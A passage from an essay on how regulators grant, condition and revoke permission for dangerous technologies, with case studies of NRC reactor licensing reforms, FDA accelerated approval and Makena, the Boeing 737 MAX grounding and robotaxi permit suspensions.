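Staged permission works best when the early stages are cheap and produce a lot of evidence. Reactor construction fits this poorly, because it is expensive and much of the evidence comes only from running the reactor. Raising the reactor's power gradually fits better, because it shows how the plant behaves before as much heat and radioactivity have built up in the fuel.

### Faster proof

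An applicant to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carries the burden of proof for both the construction permit and the operating licence. An objector must first persuade the NRC to admit a specific objection, known as a *contention*, and the applicant must then prove its case on that point.

In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to rewrite its rules and license reactors faster. Several of the resulting rules change how applicants can show that they meet the formal standard, but don't change the standard itself. For example, a company may now rely on test data from demonstration reactors authorised by the Energy Department or the War Department. It must still show that its own plant meets the NRC's requirements and identify any differences from the demonstration reactor in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes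 Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)).

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also aims to speed up contested hearings and finish most of them in about a year, under a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start soon after the NRC admits a contention, rather than waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. This may be hard on objectors, who will have to prepare their arguments without the staff's full analysis, although an early hearing might improve that analysis.

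In November the NRC narrowed the role of its advisory committee on reactor safety, which had doubts about the Lake Erie reactor. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. It would presumably still review an unfamiliar breeder reactor, but it might not review later copies of a known design.

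The changes have worried some people who favour nuclear power. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear think tank, welcomed many of the summer's proposals in its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, but asked for guardrails and for the NRC to publish the commissioners' votes and the advice they receive from staff. A letter on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) said that 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents were under revision, and questioned whether the NRC had properly studied their combined effect on safety. That question is fair because "reasonable assurance" is a judgement, and the NRC could base it on less evidence without changing the wording of the standard.

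### Conditions, inspection and change

An operating licence includes technical specifications that limit such things as temperature and pressure. If a plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. This works like an automatic suspension, since nobody has to order it, and the operator must make the case for restarting.

Licence conditions vary in how precise they are. For decades the NRC has required operators to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even when doses are already under the legal limit. In July 2026 it proposed to replace this duty with numerical thresholds. Officials argued that the old standard had produced excessive caution at very low doses. A numerical threshold makes a licence more secure because the holder knows in advance what counts as a breach, but it also removes the legal reason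 to do better than the threshold requires. In their letter, the senators expressed particular concern about this proposal.

Once a nuclear plant is running, the regulator usually has to find problems itself, even though the operator knows far more about the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore has inspectors who work on site. It can also require an operator to answer written questions under oath, so that it can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. Without such powers, putting the burden of proof on the regulator would reward operators for not disclosing problems.

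Operators may change their plants without the NRC's approval if the change would cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Otherwise they must apply for a licence amendment and show that the change is safe. The operator first judges which kind of change it is, and inspectors may check that judgement later. Under the July proposal, operators could support it with a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents such as core damage would happen. People nearby can ask for a hearing on an amendment, but the NRC may put the amendment into effect before the hearing if it finds no significant hazard.

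### New demands on old plants

The NRC's *backfit rule* limits the agency's own power to make new demands on plants it has already approved. In the 1980s the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the NRC needed to define such demands more precisely. It also recommended that only a designated official impose them, based on a documented analysis.

The eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting* defines a backfit as a change to a nuclear plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new rule or a new staff interpretation of an old one. The NRC may normally require a backfit only if it finds that the change would substantially increase public protection and that the increase justifies the cost. It must consider any relevant information about the risk of a radioactive release, workers' exposure, the cost of shutting the plant during the work, and whether extra equipment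 would create new dangers by making the plant more complicated.

The cost test does not apply in three cases: when a change is needed to make a plant comply with its existing licence or rules, when a change is needed for "adequate protection" of the public, or when the NRC is redefining adequate protection. If a plant falls below adequate protection, the NRC must order the change, whatever it costs, but the operator can usually choose the cheapest way to reach the required level. In an emergency, the NRC may act first and write up its reasons afterwards.

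Suppose a new study finds that a flood could disable a plant's backup pumps, and a flood wall would cost $40 million. If the plant is not adequately safe without the wall, the NRC must order the operator to fix the problem. If it is, the NRC can require the wall only if it shows that the wall would make the plant substantially safer and be worth the cost. Otherwise, the operator may carry on without it, even if the NRC would require one at a new plant.

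An earlier version of the rule did not make this distinction clearly. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington struck down that version because it improperly allowed the NRC to consider costs. The present test dates from 1988, according to the NRC (1998).

The Act does not define adequate protection, so the operator's security depends heavily on how the NRC uses the phrase. After the Fukushima disaster, the NRC ordered American plants to install several kinds of equipment. An NRC list of these orders classes one set of containment vents as necessary for adequate protection. The NRC justified a later order, for vents that would keep working in a severe accident, as a substantial improvement worth the cost. For instruments to monitor spent-fuel pools, it relied on an "administrative exemption" from its own rule. The NRC has a good deal of freedom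 because it can choose among grounds like these.

The rule still matters because it requires the NRC to give reasons that an operator can dispute. Without it, officials could keep adding demands until a plant became unprofitable, which would be much like revoking the licence without a hearing. In Hohfeld's terms, operators have a partial immunity against changes to their duties. Neighbours get less protection as a result, since an old plant can lawfully run below the standard for a new one. In September 2026, the NRC proposed revising how it sets new requirements for existing plants (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

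### Renewal

Congress limited reactor licences to forty years for "antitrust and financial reasons", not safety, according to the NRC, as reported by Power Magazine. Each renewal can currently extend a licence by up to twenty years. At renewal, the operator again bears the burden of proof, but mainly on whether it can manage the ageing of the plant's long-lived parts. The NRC does not reconsider the whole design.

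Most American reactors are past forty years and running on renewed licences, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would allow renewals of up to forty years. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said this could eventually lead to reactors operating for a hundred years (American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*).

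An operator that wants to run a nuclear plant for eighty years must now pass two renewal reviews, but under the proposal one could be enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) argues that operators already find and fix ageing problems in good time, which may well be true. But renewal is the only time after a plant opens when its operator has to make the case for another long period of operation, and between reviews it is up to the NRC to notice a problem.

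Some other permissions would lose their end dates. An *early site permit* settles most questions about a location before a company has chosen a reactor, and it now lasts at most twenty years. Under the July proposal it would never expire, but the company could rely on the permit's time-sensitive findings, such as those on earthquakes and population, for only twenty years without updating them. This arrangement is close to Bentham's defeasible perpetuity.

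The NRC (2025) has also proposed conditional expiry dates for some of its own rules. If it adopts both proposals, some permissions will last longer and some of the restrictions on them may lapse.

### Orders that take effect at once

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can modify, suspend or revoke a licence by issuing an order. The operator can usually have a hearing before the order takes effect. But the NRC may make the order effective immediately if public safety requires it or if the operator wilfully broke the rules, and the operator must then comply while contesting the order.

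A licensee can ask for a quick ruling that a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) order should not have taken immediate effect, arguing that it rests on mere suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. At this stage, the NRC's staff need only adequate evidence, a standard roughly equal to the probable cause that allowed New York to suspend the horse trainer John Barchi. At the full hearing, the staff carry the burden of proof because they proposed the order.

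People who live near the plant have much less influence once the company has its licence. They mostly have to persuade the NRC to take up their case, whereas earlier they could force the company to answer a well-founded objection. Anyone may petition the NRC to act against an operator, but if it declines, courts will rarely review the decision.

### Duties that outlast permission

A reactor can still be dangerous after its licence is revoked, because its fuel keeps producing heat as the radioactive products of fission decay. Immediately after shutdown, this is about 6 or 7 per cent of the heat produced at full power, or around 200 megawatts in a large reactor. A day later it has fallen to roughly half a per cent, which can still melt the fuel if the cooling fails. The reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel melted because the tsunami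 knocked out power to the cooling systems.

A regulator can't simply cancel the licence of a permanently closed nuclear reactor, because the owner would then be breaking the law by keeping fuel that it has nowhere to send. Under the rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the licence continues, even past its expiry date, as permission to possess the plant. The owner may no longer run the reactor but must still guard and cool the fuel and dismantle the plant, normally within sixty years. These duties end when the NRC terminates the licence in writing, which it does only after the owner shows that the site is clean enough.

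A licence holder's duties can grow after the licence is granted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must order changes to a spent nuclear fuel storage site if they are necessary for adequate protection, according to a copy of the regulations on the reference site CustomsMobile. It may order other changes if they would substantially increase protection and justify their cost. Similar tests apply to working reactors.

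A closed nuclear plant earns no money to cover the cost of dismantling it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore makes operators provide for that cost in advance, usually through a fund that they cannot spend on anything else. Without this money, revoking a licence might bankrupt the owner and leave the state with a dangerous plant, and a regulator who foresaw that would be reluctant to revoke. A state that wants reactor licences to be revocable in practice has to arrange for safe closure before it grants them.

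### Medicines and provisional approval

American drug law bans the sale of any new medicine that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved. The applicant must provide adequate tests of safety and "substantial evidence" that the medicine works, normally from controlled trials. If the evidence is inconclusive, the FDA must refuse approval. The law is more permissive about starting trials. A company may begin testing on people thirty days after it submits its plans, unless the FDA puts the trial on hold.

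The FDA approves a medicine for the uses stated on its label. A company with approval to sell a drug for breast cancer must produce new evidence to add lung cancer to the label. Doctors may prescribe the drug for lung cancer even without that change, because the FDA regulates what companies sell and claim but generally not how doctors practise medicine.

An ordinary FDA drug approval has no end date. Since 2007, however, the FDA has been able to order new studies or label changes when safety concerns emerge. It can also impose restrictions, such as allowing only specially certified pharmacies to dispense a drug. These measures let the agency respond to a moderate risk without taking the drug off the market.

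The FDA must withdraw a drug's approval if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or means that it is no longer *shown* to be safe, if there is no longer substantial evidence that it works, or if the application contained false statements. The FDA must first give the company notice and the chance of a hearing.

The rules favour the regulator when it withdraws permission for lack of proof. Courts have held that the FDA must first produce new evidence that raises serious doubts about a drug's safety, and that the company must then prove the drug safe. The NRC's power to revoke a licence over newly discovered conditions is similar. In both cases, new knowledge can return the regulator and the company to roughly the positions they held when the company first applied.

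If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend its approval immediately and offer a hearing soon afterwards. Congress forbade the Secretary to delegate this decision. That makes a senior politician answerable for it, though it probably also makes suspension slower and rarer.

*Accelerated approval* comes closest to a licence on probation. The FDA introduced it in 1992 for drugs that treat serious illnesses, and it is now in statute. A company may rely on an indirect sign of benefit, called a *surrogate endpoint*, if that sign is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, the FDA might approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The FDA can then require a further trial to find out.

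A company that is already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a follow-up trial, because the results can only confirm its permission to sell the drug or end it. In December 2022, while the FDA was still trying to withdraw its approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, Congress strengthened the rules. The FDA can now require the trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report their progress about every six months.

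The FDA can also use a faster procedure to withdraw these approvals if the company fails to carry out the trial diligently, the trial does not confirm the drug's benefit, other evidence leaves its safety or effectiveness unproven, or the company promotes it misleadingly. The company gets notice, an explanation, a meeting with the head of the FDA or a delegate, and a written appeal, but no trial-like hearing before the withdrawal. The public can comment, and the company can ask for the views of an expert committee if none has yet advised on the withdrawal.

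Under this scheme the FDA can withdraw approval if a trial fails or is unreasonably slow, without having to prove that the drug is useless. This handles the burden of proof better than waiting for the regulator to discover a problem, because the company must produce the missing evidence or risk losing its approval.

Accelerated approval exposes the public to a drug before the proof is complete, whereas the reactor company in the 1961 case had to complete its proof before it could operate. Patients with a fatal disease may reasonably accept that uncertainty, since waiting could kill them. It would be much harder to justify for a plant whose neighbours have not agreed to the risk and might all die in one accident. The momentum Douglas described is also a problem for medicines. By the time a trial fails, patients may believe the drug is helping them, and they will ask the FDA to keep it on the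 market.

### Separate certificates for aircraft

An American airline flight depends on several permissions from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Besides the pilots' certificates, the main ones cover the aircraft's design, the factory that built it, the individual aircraft and the airline.

| Certificate | Usual holder | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The company that designed the aircraft | The design meets the safety standards |
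| Production certificate | The manufacturer | Its factory can reliably build aircraft that match the approved design |
| Airworthiness certificate | The owner of one aircraft | That aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely |
| Air carrier certificate | The airline | It has the equipment and ability to operate safely |

The FAA can suspend or revoke one certificate without affecting the others. If a factory starts using bad rivets, the FAA can suspend its production certificate while sound aircraft keep flying. If an airline neglects its maintenance, the FAA can revoke that airline's certificate while its competitors keep flying the same model. These narrower options make the threat of withdrawal more believable, because a regulator that can only shut down everything or do nothing will often do nothing.

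A design flaw is harder to deal with because every aircraft of the type has it. The FAA usually responds with an *airworthiness directive*, a rule that forbids anyone to fly the type without a particular inspection or repair. To issue one, the agency must find that an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It can also ground a whole type by emergency order while leaving the type certificate in force, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. These measures stop the danger quickly, but they burden the airlines first, although the airlines did not design the aircraft.

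Holders of FAA licences can appeal a suspension or revocation to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA. An appeal normally puts the order on hold. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order takes effect immediately, but the holder has two days to ask the Board to review whether the emergency is real. The Board must answer within five days and decide the appeal itself within sixty. The FAA carries the burden of proof.

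These deadlines prevent the kind of open-ended delay that made Barchi's suspension unconstitutional. They also mean that a separate agency checks the regulator's claim of urgency. By contrast, an operator challenging an NRC order first goes before judges who work for the NRC. Their expertise is useful, but an operator may reasonably wonder how willing they are to tell the commissioners there was no emergency.

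Regulators can also divide permission for other technologies. In 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars but still let the company test with a safety driver. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes separate licences for AI hardware, training and deployment. Separate licences suit technologies whose parts can fail separately. They would help less with a nuclear reactor, because a defective design, a bad site and a careless operator all endanger the same neighbours, and the owner must look after the fuel whichever of them was at fault.

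When a licensing regime divides permission among several parties, knowledge is divided among them too. An airline may notice that a part keeps failing but not know why, and the designer who could explain the failure may not have heard about it. Federal rules therefore require holders of type certificates to report certain failures and defects to the FAA when they learn of them.

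## How often do regulators take licences away?

Regulators rarely revoke the licence of a business that is still operating. They are more willing to suspend a licence or restrict part of it, and many holders give up their licence before the regulator formally ends it. The figures therefore depend heavily on which of these cases they include.

### Reactors, doctors, banks and medicines

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has overseen roughly a hundred commercial power reactors at any one time since it began work in 1975. It appears never to have revoked an operating licence because a reactor was unsafe, but it has kept reactors shut for years. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close after learning that control-room operators slept on duty. Both reactors stayed shut until 1989, though the company kept its licences.

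American medical boards act more often, but still rarely. The consumer group Public Citizen counted serious disciplinary actions from 2019 to 2021 and found that even the strictest state board took fewer than two a year for every 1,000 doctors. The count included suspensions and restrictions as well as revocations.

Banks have the highest rate of closure in bad times. Between 2008 and 2013, American authorities closed 489 of roughly 8,500 federally insured banks and savings institutions, or nearly 6 per cent. In 2021 and 2022 they closed none. These closures mostly reflect insolvency, so they are a poor guide to how regulators treat solvent banks that break the rules.

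The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) lists 333 accelerated approvals of medicines up to 30 June 2025. According to a summary by the software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026), published studies put the share eventually withdrawn at 5 to 23 per cent, depending on the years covered and what the researchers counted. Companies made most of those withdrawals themselves. Citeline's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals* reports that they gave up 20 approved uses in the two years from December 2020, almost all for cancer drugs. The share that the FDA ended against a company's wishes would be close to zero.

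Regulators may rarely revoke licences because the threat of revocation is enough to make companies comply. Suppose a company could save $2 million by skipping a repair, and its licence is worth $500 million. If it cares only about money, it will make the repair as long as it thinks skipping it carries more than a 0.4 per cent chance of losing the licence. But revocations may also be rare because regulators are unwilling to carry out the threat. If the company knows the regulator would never dare to close it, the threat gives it no reason to make the repair, however much the licence is worth.

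One way to tell these apart is to look at holders whom the regulator has caught in a serious failing. The cancer drugs suggest that the threat of withdrawal works. Mezher (2021), in *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals*, reported that Bristol Myers Squibb, AstraZeneca, Merck and Roche each gave up an approved use after talks with the FDA, which was reviewing approvals whose follow-up trials had fallen short. However, a large company that gives up one use of a cancer drug can often keep selling it for others, so it has much less reason to fight a withdrawal than a company whose product has only one approved use.

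### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, offers the best-known theory of how revocations can matter even when they are rare. It arranges a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion, which regulators use most, is at the base. Above it are warnings, fines, prosecution and suspension, with revocation at the top. A regulator starts at the base, moves up when the licence holder refuses to cooperate, and comes back down when the holder improves.

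The theory suits two kinds of company. One that cares only about profit will cooperate early, because every further step costs it more. One that wants to obey the law may resent a regulator that begins with a fine, and then do only the minimum. The regulator usually can't tell which kind a company is, and a conversation is an easy way to find out. The middle steps also make the threat of revocation more believable, as the FAA's separate certificates do.

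Researchers have had trouble testing the theory of responsive regulation. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) observed that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole, and that it has at least two versions. In the "tit for tat" version, the regulator answers each move by the company in kind. In another, which draws on restorative justice, the regulator tries to repair the harm and win the company's commitment.

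The review in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) began with more than 1,000 articles that cited the book *Responsive Regulation* and found only 30 that directly measured how well responsive regulation performed. Across the 24 separate cases they covered, it did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or the result depended on how officials applied it. The successes included higher sales-tax revenue in Florida and greater energy savings by Chinese firms, but half of the favourable results were not quantified. Many of the studies also took place within five years of the change, which may be too soon to judge its effects.

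Braithwaite lists more favourable evidence, including a 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues of research on corporate crime. They found that a mix of measures seemed to deter companies better than any single one. That is encouraging for the pyramid, but it doesn't show that revocation has to be at the top. Regulators revoke licences so seldom that the effect of revocation is very hard to isolate.

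The reviewed studies suggest why the approach sometimes fails. Inspectors with wide discretion and little training apply it inconsistently, and companies that don't know the rules well may see each escalation as bullying. Regulators may also pursue easy cases and avoid hard ones. This would be serious for dangerous technologies, because the hardest cases often involve large companies with good lawyers.

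The pyramid also relies on repeated dealings, since the regulator learns from how a company responds to a mild measure. That works for a restaurant with a dirty kitchen, but a reactor's first serious failure may be the one the licence was supposed to prevent, so the regulator sometimes has to start with a severe measure.

### Makena

Makena was an injection to prevent premature birth in women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011, relying on a trial of 463 women. In that trial, 37.1 per cent of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9 per cent of those on a placebo. The FDA required a larger trial to find out whether the babies were healthier.

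The larger trial, with about 1,700 women, failed. According to Wayne State University's *Chair highlights press release of AMAG PHARMACEUTICALS Announcement of TOP-LINE Results* (2019), the maker announced in March 2019 that 11.0 per cent of the treated women had given birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent of those on placebo. Serious illness or death among the babies was about equally common in both groups.

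The FDA ended the approval on 6 April 2023, just over four years after the announcement. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) gives most of the dates. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, 19 months after the announcement. The company asked for a hearing within days, but the agency took ten months to grant it and another fourteen to hold it. The decision came almost six months after that. The hearing caused much of the delay, but more than a third of the time had passed before the company had a proposal to contest.

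Part of the early delay came from disagreement among experts. An expert panel voted narrowly for withdrawal in 2019, and KFF Health News' *Call For FDA To Withdraw Preterm Birth Drug Divides Doctors and Insurers* described doctors as torn between the two trials. The first had enrolled high-risk American women, while the second enrolled mostly lower-risk women abroad. The manufacturer, by then called Covis, argued that the drug might still help the women at highest risk. FDA scientists searched the data for a group that the drug helped and did not find one. At the hearing in October 2022, all fifteen voting advisers agreed that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies, and thirteen thought the evidence did not show that the drug prevented premature birth.

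The delay was profitable. The Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025) estimates that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, spent $354.8 million on Makena from 2019 to 2021, and another $7.4 million on generic versions. A little of that spending came before the trial failed. At least 66,260 women in the programme made a claim for Makena or a generic.

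Insurers could have refused to pay for Makena without waiting for the FDA. But Pink Sheet's *Makena's Reimbursement Coverage Remained Unchanged After Confirmatory Trial Failure* reported that their coverage did not change after the trial, and that researchers at Tufts Medical Center suggested the FDA may have encouraged this by leaving the drug on sale. A failed trial alone does sometimes reduce a drug's use. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, described research in which use of several cancer drugs fell after their follow-up trials failed. Medicaid claims for Makena and its generics also fell, though the pandemic may explain part of that.

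Covis was not accused of breaking any rule when it lost its product, Makena. According to Fortune (2023), Makena was the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA formally forced off the market. In 2011 the agency had ended Avastin's approval for breast cancer against its maker's wishes, but the drug stayed on sale for other cancers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had sent false readings to software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let airlines keep flying the 737 MAX while Boeing redesigned the software.

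On 10 March 2019 a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the model on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did, citing satellite tracking data and wreckage that linked the two crashes.

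China and the FAA had much the same information on 11 March, but they placed the burden of proof differently. China considered two similar crashes of a new model enough reason to ground it until someone showed that it was safe. The FAA waited for evidence of a common cause. Its approach avoids needless groundings, and would have looked sensible if a bomb had caused the second crash. But airlines could replace the MAX with other aircraft at a bearable cost, while a third crash might have killed another 150 people. The FAA already had the December estimate, and should have acted sooner.

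The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding and a redesign of its flight-control software. European regulators waited until January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed flights in 2023. Boeing kept its type certificate and its production certificate throughout. It still lost more than $20 billion and dismissed its chief executive, and in 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS, part of that software.

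### Robotaxis

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) escalated its enforcement against the robotaxi company Cruise within a few months. In August 2023, after one of Cruise's cars collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

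The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. It considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresentation. Officials said the company had shown them a video that ended before the dragging, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted the playback at meetings with officials, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

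The suspension had no end date. Within days, Cruise took its driverless cars off roads nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business. For a young company that depends on investors, an open-ended suspension can have much the same effect as revocation.

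In April 2026 California gave its DMV the power to restrict an operator's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which its cars may drive, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). On 11 November the agency used a power of this kind to bar driverless cars run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates this to 5 November and adds that the next day another car tried to pass police who were slowing traffic.

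Six days is quick, but Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same fault. In June it told federal regulators about more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. The fault returned after the rides resumed later in the year. The DMV's order covers Waymo's permits both to carry passengers and to test without a driver, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo may still use ordinary streets, and it may test on freeways with a specialist in the car. Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

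Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company cites a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. That figure may be right, and it would be a good argument against taking the cars off every road, but a weaker one against taking them off freeways. A car can be safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous to a road crew.

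China acted more broadly. On 31 March 2026 more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze in traffic in Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours, according to Fortune (2026). The authorities suspended Baidu's service in the city and stopped issuing new permits nationwide, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. They resumed issuing permits after a review that ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the outage by then. A freeze on new permits is easy to impose because it takes nothing from existing holders, but this one also held back rivals whose cars had not failed.

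Tesla's case comes closest to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. In November 2023 the California DMV accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". A judge proposed a 30-day suspension of its licences to make and sell cars. In December 2025 the DMV instead gave Tesla 60 days to change its marketing, and Tesla dropped "Autopilot" in California in time to avoid suspension (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)). The threat worked, but more than four years after the disputed marketing began in May 2021.

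### What gets in the way

When a regulator closes a licensed service, the people who depend on it are hurt first. Banking has the best solution, which is to appoint a caretaker. When regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, the federal deposit insurer took it over and opened a temporary bank to replace it. Customers could use their money on Monday, and another bank bought most of the business about two weeks later. This was expensive because the government chose to protect even deposits above the insured limit, and the failure cost the insurance fund roughly $20 billion. Britain has a similar arrangement for railways. In 2021 a publicly owned operator took over the Southeastern network and kept the trains running, after the private operator had failed to declare more than £25 million it owed the taxpayer.

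A caretaker must be able to run the service safely. Another bank can look after deposits, but nobody could have taken over the 737 MAX and quickly made it safe. When the product itself is defective, partial suspension is usually more useful, provided the regulator can separate the dangerous use from the rest. California could do this with Waymo because a freeway ban is easy to define and check.

Regulators also hesitate to impose large losses on a company and its workers, a pressure that Justice Douglas worried about in 1961. In late 2001 the NRC's staff prepared an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. In March workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's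 inspector general concluded that the staff had delayed the shutdown largely to limit the company's financial loss.

Automatic rules are meant to take such decisions out of officials' hands. Since 1991, American law has generally required regulators to close a bank within 90 days once its capital falls to a critical level. But the GAO found in 2011 that banks that failed under this system had still caused heavy losses to the insurance fund, because the rule is triggered by low capital, and capital tends to fall long after a bank's troubles begin.

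Automatic expiry has a different weakness, because someone still has to refuse a renewal. The European Union gives some medicines conditional approvals that last only a year. Translarna, a drug for a severe muscle-wasting disease, received one in 2014. In September 2023, the EU's expert committee advised against renewing it, but patients and the company objected, and the European Commission asked the committee to look again. The approval did not end until March 2025.

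In California, expiry dates and help for workers were not enough to close a nuclear plant. In 2016 the owner of Diablo Canyon agreed with unions and environmental groups to shut it when its licences ran out in 2024 and 2025. The plan won over the unions by including payments to employees and money for the surrounding area. But in 2022 the state decided it still needed the electricity and offered the owner a loan of up to $1.4 billion to keep the plant open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the reactors run past their expiry dates while it considered renewal.

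Litigation and hearings are easier to shorten. Congress changed the accelerated approval process in 2022, but the changes did not apply to cases already under way, including Makena's. The FDA first used them against Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and made its final decision in February 2024, less than eight months later, compared with 30 months for Makena. This was an easy test, since the company had already stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States. Withdrawing a popular drug with no substitute would be a better test of the new procedure.

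Regulators get much of their evidence from the company with the most to lose from it. Cruise knew about the dragging before the DMV did, and Boeing's staff knew more about MCAS than the FAA did. Independent data can free regulators from this dependence, as satellite tracking did after the Ethiopian crash. Regulators can also do more of the checking themselves. In late 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing approve individual new MAX aircraft on its behalf. Even so, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in January 2024 because workers had not refitted four bolts and the final checks had missed the error. The FAA then capped production at 38 aircraft a month and did not raise the cap until October 2025. The cap gave Boeing a continuing financial reason to fix its factory, which a single fine would not have done.

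Industry influence is the hardest obstacle to measure. On 12 March 2019 Boeing's chief executive telephoned President Trump to vouch for the MAX, and the FAA did not ground the plane until the next day, though the call may have made no difference. Governments have tried to reduce such influence by separating regulators from the officials who promote an industry. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission for this reason in 1974, and Japan created an independent nuclear regulator after Fukushima. In November 2024 the Japanese regulator formally refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart, because there might be an active fault beneath it. It was the first refusal under the post-Fukushima rules and came more than nine years after the owner applied. The reactor had been shut since 2011, so the regulator could take its time without exposing anyone to the danger.

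## What does it cost to make a permission revocable?

A power to revoke licences can be worth having even if the regulator rarely uses it, because nobody knows at the start which technologies will turn out badly. But it also makes companies less willing to invest, since they cannot recover what they spent on a reactor or a factory if they lose the licence. Economists have built simple models of both effects. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how soon people discover the danger and who pays when the activity stops.

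### The value of being able to stop

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*. The idea entered environmental economics through two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a society should decide whether to develop a natural area when it cannot undo the development and does not yet know what it would lose. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average, and treat that figure as certain, make too many irreversible decisions, even if they do not mind risk.

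Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains why with a model of two periods. A planner who leaves the land alone in the first period finds out what each use would bring in the second, and then picks the better one. A planner who has to settle both periods at the start can only pick the use that looks better on average. The planner who waits does at least as well in the second period, because

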